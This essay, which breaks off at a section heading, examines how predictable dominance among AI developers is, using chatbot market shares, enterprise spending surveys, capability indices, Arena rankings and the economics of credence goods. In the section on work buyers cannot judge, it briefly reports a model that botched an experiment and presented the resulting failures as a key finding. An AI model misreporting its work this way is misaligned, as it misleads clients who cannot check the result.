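# How Predictable Is It Which AI Developers and Models Come to Dominate?

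## AI developers, their markets and how dominance is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, code or other output in reply to a request. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts its training text well, and then train it further to follow instructions. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes more computing power, money and expertise than most organisations can obtain. A few companies therefore supply most of the models that people and firms use.

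In late 2026, three American developers stand out. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the assistant ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Google makes Gemini, and Anthropic makes Claude. xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, are behind them. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen).

An AI developer is dominant if it holds a large and lasting share of a stated market by a stated measure. Both need to be stated because the choice can greatly change the result. In 2026 ChatGPT's share of the consumer market ranged from 46% to 81% depending on what was counted, and two investment firms named different developers as the leader in sales to businesses within eight weeks of each other.

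### From developer to user

Other businesses often stand between the developer and the person who uses a model. For example, a programmer who works in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, pays Cursor. Cursor sends each request to a model, which may be one of Anthropic's, through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to call another. Cursor pays for this access by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. The model runs in a data centre that may belong to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or to a company that specialises in inference (running finished models rather than training them), such as Fireworks or Together. The model thus reaches the user through a cloud or inference provider and then an application, and payment passes through the same businesses in reverse order.

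Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in the yearly market report of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. They spent $19 billion on applications, $12.5 billion on access to models through APIs, and most of the rest on infrastructure for training. The estimate excludes chips and model hosting, so it understates the revenue of the parts of the supply chain closest to the hardware.

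Some companies occupy several links in the supply chain at once. Google trains models, rents out data centres, runs its own assistant and controls the Android system on which many people open it. Microsoft is strongest in applications. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found Microsoft's products ahead in both workplace chat and coding tools, although those products rely heavily on other developers' models. Model developers have meanwhile moved into applications themselves. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), annual spending on their own coding tools rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all other coding tools reached $10 billion. Anthropic, for example, now competes with the coding tool Cursor while also selling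 it models.

Three markets need separate treatment. In the first, ordinary users choose a chatbot, which is often free and usually offered by the company that developed the model. In the second, businesses buy access to models for their products and staff, and can use different developers' models for different tasks. The third is for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer may earn nothing from copies that run on other people's machines, so a heavily used model may bring in little revenue.

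### What there is to predict

Predicting which AI developers will dominate involves three questions: how concentrated the market will be, which firm will lead it, and how long that firm will stay ahead. Some of these may be easier to answer in advance than others. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together held 69% of business use in 2023, 88% in 2025 and 95% in September 2026. A forecast in 2023 that a few companies would take nearly the whole market would have been right, but OpenAI, which had half the market that year, had lost its lead by the middle of 2025.

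A forecaster may also fail for two different reasons. The forecaster may lack information that somebody else has or that better research could supply, such as how good an unreleased model is or how much computing power a company has ordered. Or the outcome may be uncertain even to someone who knows everything about the starting point. A thought experiment shows the difference: the market of November 2022 starts over many times from identical conditions, with the same firms, staff, money and half-finished models. If OpenAI came to lead in every run, its success was predictable in principle, even if people failed to predict it at the time. If the leader varied from run to run, the market was inherently unpredictable to some degree.

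A standard identity in probability makes this exact. Let *S* be a developer's eventual market share and *C* the complete starting conditions. Then

Var(*S*) = Var(E[*S* | *C*]) + E[Var(*S* | *C*)]

The left side is the total uncertainty of a forecaster who does not know *C*. Var(E[*S* | *C*]) is the part that comes from not knowing the starting conditions, and a perfectly informed forecaster would not have it. E[Var(*S* | *C*)] is the inherent unpredictability, measured as the average spread of outcomes between runs with the same starting conditions.

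Market shares can show who leads, by how much, and whether the lead has changed, but they cannot by themselves show how much of the lead was due to luck. We observe only one run of history. A firm with 55% of a market might have won in every rerun or in only one of five, and its share would be the same in either case.

### Market share and concentration

A market share is a firm's part of some total. Anyone computing one must choose the unit (people, visits, minutes, tokens or dollars), the firms that make up the total, and the place and period. Each of these choices affects the result, as the consumer figures below show.

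The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A market of four firms with 25% each has an HHI of 4 × 625 = 2,500. A market with one firm at 70% and three at 10% each has an HHI of 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, and a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Because the shares are squared, large firms make up most of the total and small ones barely affect it, which helps when the small firms' shares are unknown. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is 4 in the first example and about 1.9 in the second.

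The HHI measures only concentration. It would not change if ChatGPT and Gemini swapped shares, and a market whose leader changes every year can have the same HHI as one that has had the same leader for a decade.

### Consumer chatbots

Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use, counts each assistant's unique users across its app and website. According to its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), ChatGPT's share by this measure fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. The squares of these shares add up to about 3,030 (2,153 + 767 + 106). The remaining 15.6% would add at most about 240, if one firm held all of it. The market therefore looked about as concentrated as one with three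 equal firms.

Five months later, the marketing firm Graphite produced a very different estimate, with ChatGPT accounting for 61.35 billion of the roughly 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) adds that no rival reached 10%. ChatGPT's share alone contributes 81² = 6,561 to the HHI, and the five rivals bring the total to between 6,630 and 6,740, about the same concentration as a market with 1.5 equal-sized firms.

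ChatGPT did not double its hold on the public over one summer. The two companies counted different things.

Sensor Tower's percentages appear to be shares of summed user counts. Tech Newsday reports 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by its percentage share gives nearly the same total, about 2.4 billion. If so, a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice in the total, and ChatGPT reaches a higher proportion of AI users than its 46.4% share. That proportion equals the share multiplied by the average number of assistants per user. If the average were 1.5, for instance, ChatGPT would reach about 70% of AI users.

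Overlap of this kind is common. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February survey in which 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These figures add up to 116%, so some adults must use more than one chatbot. If market share is computed the way Sensor Tower's figures suggest, ChatGPT's share in Pew's data is 44/116, or 38%, whereas its reach is 44% of all adults, including those who use no chatbot.

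A user count also gives the same weight to someone who opens an assistant once a month as to someone who has it open all day. *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's own summary (Huang, 2026), reports monthly use of about 215 minutes per person for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Weighting each assistant's users by those minutes is rough, but it raises ChatGPT's share from 55% of the three assistants' combined users to about 71% of their combined time. This removes much of the gap between Sensor Tower's and Graphite's figures.

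Market shares based only on website visits leave out mobile apps, where ChatGPT is strongest. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb estimates, as Graphite did, but counts only website visits. ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to seven assistants in October, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, for an HHI of about 3,970. Momentic's monthly changes imply about 5.9 billion ChatGPT web visits in September. If Graphite counted web visits the same way, nine tenths of ChatGPT's 61 billion sessions took place in its app, compared with roughly seven tenths for the five rivals. An earlier Graphite study found that mobile apps accounted for 83% of AI use worldwide.

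Sessions and minutes are the better guide to habit and to how much people rely on one assistant. User counts better show how many people a rival already reaches, and so how easily they could shift more of their use to it. Neither the 46% figure nor the 81% figure is enough on its own to show whether ChatGPT's dominance is over or secure.

Each of these counts also has gaps. Momentic excludes Meta AI, which has no separate website, and the large Chinese assistants, including Doubao. It also misses the use of Gemini inside Android and Google's office software, and of Copilot inside Windows. The companies' own totals are not directly comparable, because OpenAI reports weekly users (1.2 billion in September) and Google reports monthly users (950 million for the Gemini app in July). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has built a measure from unique, deduplicated visitors, described in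 *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), but it covers only the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that people can use a model more intensely without opening it more often, since newer models may process many more tokens in a single session.

The leading assistant and its share of visits also vary by country. In Momentic's figures for September 2026, ChatGPT led in 16 of 18 countries outside the United States, with 68% of visits in Britain and 47% in Vietnam. Gemini narrowly led in Italy, with 44.8% to ChatGPT's 43.5%. In China, DeepSeek had 73% of visits to the seven assistants Momentic counted, though domestic services that it did not count are larger there.

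Tracking a trend requires a single measure over a long period, and web visits are the best available. The shares in this table come from Momentic, and the HHI is computed from all seven assistants.

| Share of web visits (%) | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
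| Claude | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| HHI | 6,040 | 5,580 | 4,740 | 3,840 | 3,970 |

Concentration fell by more than a third in fourteen months and then levelled off. ChatGPT's share fell to 53.7% in May 2026 and then recovered slightly, while Gemini's has fallen every month since June. App data show a similar trend up to the spring. In Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT's worldwide share of daily users among seven chatbot apps fell from 73% to 57% between August 2025 and February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 9% to 25%.

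A product's market share can fall even when its use does not. ChatGPT's web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026, so its share of web visits fell because its rivals grew. Graphite's broader count of sessions was also flat for a year, then began to climb again in July 2026. However, Apptopia found that ChatGPT's app lost daily users for three consecutive months in early 2026, so market growth does not fully explain the falling share.

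Huang reports that in early March 2026, large numbers of people in the United States removed ChatGPT from their phones after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War. Anthropic had declined a partnership with the Pentagon, and many of those who left ChatGPT appear to have gone to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. Claude's web visits more than doubled, from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, and did not fall back afterwards. Anthropic had also released a stronger model in early February, so politics does not explain all of the growth. Still, a forecaster who looked only at model quality would have had no reason to expect a jump in March.

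### Business purchases of model access

A developer can lead one market while holding a very small share of another. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude below 0.5% of the mobile assistant market in December 2025. In the same month, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%.

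In January 2026, however, Wang and colleagues reported from a survey by Andreessen Horowitz that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models. In the same survey, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production (in live systems rather than trials), and 44% used Anthropic's. Each investment firm's survey placed first a developer in which the firm had invested, Anthropic for Menlo Ventures and OpenAI for Andreessen Horowitz. Both firms disclose these investments, which are a reason for caution about either number, but the surveys differ enough in design that they could disagree without bias.

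Menlo asked 495 decision-makers at US enterprises what proportion of their AI workloads ran on each model. To estimate dollars spent through APIs, Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each enterprise or start-up application and checked them against published financial results. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at Global 2000 companies, all with revenue of at least $500 million and most of them multinational. An outside vendor picked these participants from its own database, not at random. This survey left out start-ups that make AI coding tools.

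That last exclusion probably matters most. Anthropic is strongest in coding, where Menlo estimates it has 54% of the market to OpenAI's 21%. Companies like Cursor buy enormous quantities of tokens, so excluding them also removes a large part of Anthropic's revenue. Large corporations tended to adopt OpenAI's models early for chatbots and customer support, and many keep older versions because they work well enough. The raw answers would be needed to tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

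Counting customers gives yet another ranking. Wang and colleagues cite a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. These figures are consistent with Menlo's, because a company that spends ten times as much on Claude as on GPT counts as one customer of each. Andreessen Horowitz found that 81% of the companies it surveyed used or tested three or more families of models, a practice known as multi-homing.

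Newer figures have widened the disagreement. In Menlo's September 2026 survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, run by the polling company Morning Consult, Anthropic had 55% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A month earlier, the news site VentureBeat had asked enterprises which platform they mainly used to build and coordinate AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that, of the 162 enterprises that named one, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Only 38% of the firms that had Anthropic's platform made it their main one. A company can run Claude models on another company's platform, and many seem to do so. By late 2026, Anthropic probably led in business spending on tokens, and OpenAI in the number of businesses that use it and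 build on its tools.

Menlo's series is the only one that goes back to 2023, but its mid-2025 edition is not directly comparable with the others. That edition, Menlo Ventures (2025), measured share of production use instead of spending and drew on a smaller sample, 150 technical leaders according to BigDATAwire (2025). The 2024 figures come from a passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

| Menlo's estimates (%) | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 (use) | Late 2025 (spending) | Sept 2026 (spending) |
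|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 34 | 25 | 27 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 55 |
| Google | 7 | – | 20 | 21 | 9 |

Among businesses, the leader changed and the HHI then rose from about 2,800 in late 2025 to about 4,070 in September 2026, whereas the consumer market kept the same leader and became less concentrated. Google lost more than half its share in under a year, which shows the risk of extrapolating any of these series in a straight line.

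Only Menlo reports that the leader changed, but Wang and colleagues also found Anthropic gaining at OpenAI's expense, with the proportion of large companies using Anthropic rising by 25% between May 2025 and the end of the year. The executives expected little change. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports their forecast for 2026 as 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Menlo's September figures are very different, but the samples differ too much to show that the executives were wrong.

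### Open-weight models

The market share of open-weight models is almost five times as large when measured in tokens as when measured in dollars. In September 2026 these models processed 19% of the tokens that US businesses used, up from 11% a year before, but received 4% of the spending, down from 6%. The difference is due to price. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an account of the Menlo survey in a Chinese business daily, gives the average price of a million tokens as $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for 4.2% of spending, close to the reported 4%. The gap is likely to matter more as agents take over the work, because they read and write far more text than people do. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers access hundreds of models, agents sent 79% of all tokens by November 2026, according to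 OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

The lead in this small market changed hands in under a year. In December 2025 Tully and colleagues described Meta's Llama as the open-weight model that enterprises used most, and put all Chinese models together at roughly a tenth of enterprise open-weight use. By September 2026 Chinese developers had 89% of US business spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi alone had 61%, though Moonshot had hardly any American business customers a year earlier. DeepSeek had 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%, while Llama had fallen to 7%. The earlier figure measures use and the later one spending, but that difference could not explain so large a reversal. The HHI for this market is about 4,130, slightly above the figure for model access as a whole.

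## What quality means for an AI model and how long a lead lasts

A model's quality can explain its popularity only if quality is judged by something other than popularity. For example, Kimi displaced Llama in the open-weight market within a year, and the obvious explanation is that Kimi had become the better model. If the only evidence that Kimi was better is that more people used it, that explanation is circular, and no one could have used it to predict the winner beforehand.

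Four measures of a model's quality avoid circular reasoning because they don't depend on how many customers the model has. They are scores on standard tests, votes by users who can't see which model they are judging, success at real work, and performance for the price. Which model is best often depends on the measure.

### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark is of limited use for ranking frontier models, because they all get nearly full marks if it is easy and nearly none if it is very hard. Different developers also report results on different benchmarks. A capability index deals with both problems by combining many results into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks, has the longest record of leaders.

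The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how steeply scores rise with capability near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

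Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the table of benchmark scores. It doesn't use information about who made a model, when they made it, how much computing power they used, or how well it sold. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

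Under the formula, one extra point of capability raises a model's expected score by a quarter of the slope on a benchmark of about the right difficulty, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. A two-point lead therefore adds 4 to 10 percentage points on such benchmarks, and almost nothing on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of ECI points, like that of IQ points, depends on statistical assumptions, so the step from 130 to 140 need not equal the step from 140 to 150. This undermines claims that one lead was twice as large as another, but it doesn't affect the order of the models. Benchmark scores also seem to reflect several skills, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* models them using four abilities instead of one. If two models are strong at different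 things, their order depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

### Leads of models and leads of developers

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini (96), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), GPT-5 (61) and o3-pro (58). From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and Epoch AI puts the median lead at about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps from one leader to the next have also become smaller and more frequent.

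These figures count leads by model, but a developer's new model often overtakes one of its own. Five of the six longest leads belong to OpenAI. In December 2024, o1 took the top place from o1-mini, so OpenAI led without a break for 194 days. Epoch AI's scores and release dates allow the same count for the ten months to June 2026.

| Leading model | Developer | Took the lead | ECI score | Days in the lead |
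|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 23, 2026 | 161.3 | still ahead in June |

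The leading developer has been fairly stable by this measure, even though the leading model is soon overtaken. Seven models led in this period, but the developer changed only twice, when Google took the lead for 23 days and when OpenAI took it back. Over the whole record, from GPT-4's release to mid-June 2026, OpenAI led for at least 890 of 1,190 days, or about three quarters of the time.

OpenAI's lead was weaker than the table suggests. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when it is well within the margin of error. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.3 points less. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data. In another edition, Epoch AI estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at 156.6 instead of 155.1, which would have given Google two more weeks in the lead from February 19. Much of OpenAI's time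 in the lead also depended on its Pro versions, which are slower and cost more than its standard models. Without them, Anthropic would have led for a week in April 2026 and again from June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5.

The contest became even closer in the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 at 166, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed Claude Opus 5.5 joint first with GPT-6 Astra. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. The average gap in score has been 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

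### Performance for the price

Few buyers want the most capable model regardless of price. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) therefore tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the highest performance available at each price. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both at least as good and cheaper. Suppose one model scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, a second scores 50 and costs $1, and a third scores 45 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not because the second scores higher and costs less.

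The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a place on it lasts only a few months. This is some evidence of strong competition among model developers, which is how the OECD interprets it, but developers on the frontier need not be rivals. A small model may be there because nobody else sells one as cheap, even if it takes no customers from the most capable model. The OECD also counted 47 developers making language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, so one would expect more of them to reach the frontier.

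Quality-adjusted prices per token fell by nearly 80% over those 27 months. The price of a completed task may have fallen less or even risen, since agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Price lists can mislead for the same reason. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran AI models on programming tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and recorded the total bill. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, costing $75 and $120 respectively. The older Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 and cost $146. The three models would look almost the same if ranked by success rate alone, but the most expensive cost nearly twice as much as the cheapest.

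### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). People marked the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and four other models. All six, including the two at the top of the ECI, fell short of the standard for employees.

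A model that ranks first on Epoch AI's index therefore may not be able to do a job unaided, and models with similar scores can get different results at work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fewer than three points separate these models on Epoch AI's index, where Fable 5 is just ahead of Opus 4.8.

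Part of the explanation is probably that small differences in reliability compound over a long project, and a client accepts the project only if nearly everything in it is right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 20-step job 36% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the job 54% of the time. Complete success is still rare on the hardest tests. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5, the leader on its test of long office projects, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

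Models are also better at some kinds of work than others. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the next versions, tested on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Independent testers can therefore disagree about which model leads without either being wrong. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1, whereas Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

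Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that frontier models are largely undifferentiated, and that customers can easily see this because the models score similarly on hundreds of benchmarks. The work tests are evidence against the second claim, because similar benchmark scores hid a twofold difference in finished projects. The first claim may still hold over a longer period, because three developers keep catching up with one another. Narayanan and Kapur think the products that developers build on models, such as ChatGPT, are much less interchangeable.

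### What users prefer when they cannot see the name

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, measures quality by asking users to vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Because a famous brand cannot sway the vote directly, a good record on Arena is evidence that a model has appeal that doesn't come from its popularity.

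An average of such votes assumes that there is one order of merit for everybody. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this with 128,317 Arena comparisons of 105 models. They treated each vote as a choice between two answers of different value to the user (or neither, if both were bad). In outline,

value = model's general appeal + taste × style − weight on accuracy × inaccuracy + chance

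Style covers thirteen features, such as length, tables, emoji and tone. Another AI model graded every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The analysis allows taste and the weight on accuracy to vary by user and by prompt, and uses the votes to estimate how much they vary. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users varied widely in how much they cared about it.

The economists then took ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and used the fitted model to predict which answer each kind of user would like best. They compared these choices with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model of the ten. Choosing the answer by the prompt alone would beat that baseline 54% of the time, where 50% means no improvement. Choosing by both prompt and user would beat it 65% of the time. When both were used, the most often chosen model was the best choice for only 29% of the combinations of user and prompt,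 and the top two together for 45%. The chosen models had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The votes date from the summers of 2024 and 2025, so the models are old and the exact percentages may not hold for those of late 2026. A more basic limitation is that the 29% comes from choosing among answers the models had already written. One model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality between attempts by about as much as is gained by choosing the right model for that prompt, so some of the apparent variation in which model is best is luck. When the model had to be chosen before it answered, as when a person decides which app to open, the best method won only 54% of the time.

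Differences in taste also don't guarantee that several developers will survive. Fradkin and colleagues also told Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user liked, and its answers then beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time on a subset of 100 prompts. That is as good as choosing among ten models. A dominant developer whose assistant remembers each user's preferences could therefore serve most tastes alone.

### How developers can inflate a ranking

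Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which works like chess ratings. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The method assumes that each rating is a fair sample of a model's results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let a few developers break this assumption by privately testing many unreleased versions, publishing the rating of the best one and withdrawing the rest. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

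Publishing only the highest-rated of several versions raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of several ratings tends to be one that the error pushed up. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margin of error for the identical copies was about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

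A gain of 22 points means winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. No user would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded field. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. The live experiment is therefore better evidence.

Access to data gave the favoured developers a second advantage. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix, its win rate on a test that closely mirrors Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little at other tasks. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, though they disclose this and their experiments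 do not depend on readers trusting them.

Private testing did not make Llama 4 a strong model. Its Maverick version scores 133 on the ECI, well below the 142 scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. Developers can also tune models to the tests behind an index, and some of the scores Epoch AI uses come from the developers themselves. But raising a model's average across 50 benchmarks takes more effort than raising its score on one leaderboard.

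### Work that the buyer cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, after using it. With a credence good, such as a car repair or medical treatment, the buyer may never find out. For example, a car may run after a repair, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

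AI work is a credence good when the user lacks the skill to check it and nobody can later trace its mistakes to the model. For example, in one of Epoch AI's office tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues noticed because designing such experiments is their job. A client without that background would have received a tidy report with a false conclusion and might well have been satisfied with it.

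So the same request can be an experience good for an expert and a credence good for a beginner. Programming is closer to an experience good than most AI work because code can be tested, although a security flaw can stay hidden for years. For most people, legal, medical and financial advice is closer to a credence good, and everyday chat is in between. Arena users tended to prefer answers that the grading model scored as more accurate, so they can detect some differences in quality.

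Even users who can check every answer learn slowly which model is better. In the Arena data, differences between models made up only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Given those figures, a user who asked two models different questions would need roughly 80 answers from each to detect a typical difference between them. A large company can run such a test before signing a contract, but hardly any individuals will, so most people have to rely on things such as rankings, brands or other people's choices.

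### Which kinds of quality could explain dominance

Quality can explain a developer's dominance only if buyers can perceive it, or trust someone who does, and if the advantage lasts, or keeps returning, for as long as the dominance does. No single model's lead has lasted that long. ChatGPT has been the most used assistant for years, but no model since GPT-4 has led in quality for even 100 days.

OpenAI's repeated leads on the ECI are a better explanation, since they cover most of the period since 2023. They could explain ChatGPT's position if ordinary users noticed gaps of a few points, which the Arena data make doubtful, or if those users followed experts who did. They cannot explain Anthropic's rise among businesses, because OpenAI was ahead on the index for most of the year in which Anthropic overtook it in Menlo's surveys. Quality at software engineering explains that rise much better,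 because programmers can test what they buy and Anthropic's models have recently led in that field by more than the general index shows. Performance for the price could explain why Chinese open-weight models process so many tokens, since they cost less than a fifth of the average price of closed models and are a few months behind them. Testing whether use follows these kinds of quality requires data on what customers did after each release.

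GPT-4 was the best model for a year, the longest lead any developer has had. That lead began four months after ChatGPT's launch, while the public was choosing a chatbot for the first time. OpenAI had both the best model and the best-known product that year, so quality and early popularity explain ChatGPT's success in that period equally well.

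## Social influence: experiments that run the same market many times

Quality and early popularity are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A good product attracts early users. Later users then feel reassured that so many people already use it, and may never compare it with anything else.

Studying more developers would not show how much luck contributes to dominance. If quality and market share went together across twenty firms, it could be because buyers recognise quality, or because only good products survive their first few months and luck then decides which of them dominates. The winner has real merits in both cases, so its success is easy to explain afterwards. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to run the same market again from the same start. Nobody can do that with chatbots, but three researchers at Columbia University did it with songs.

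### The Music Lab experiments

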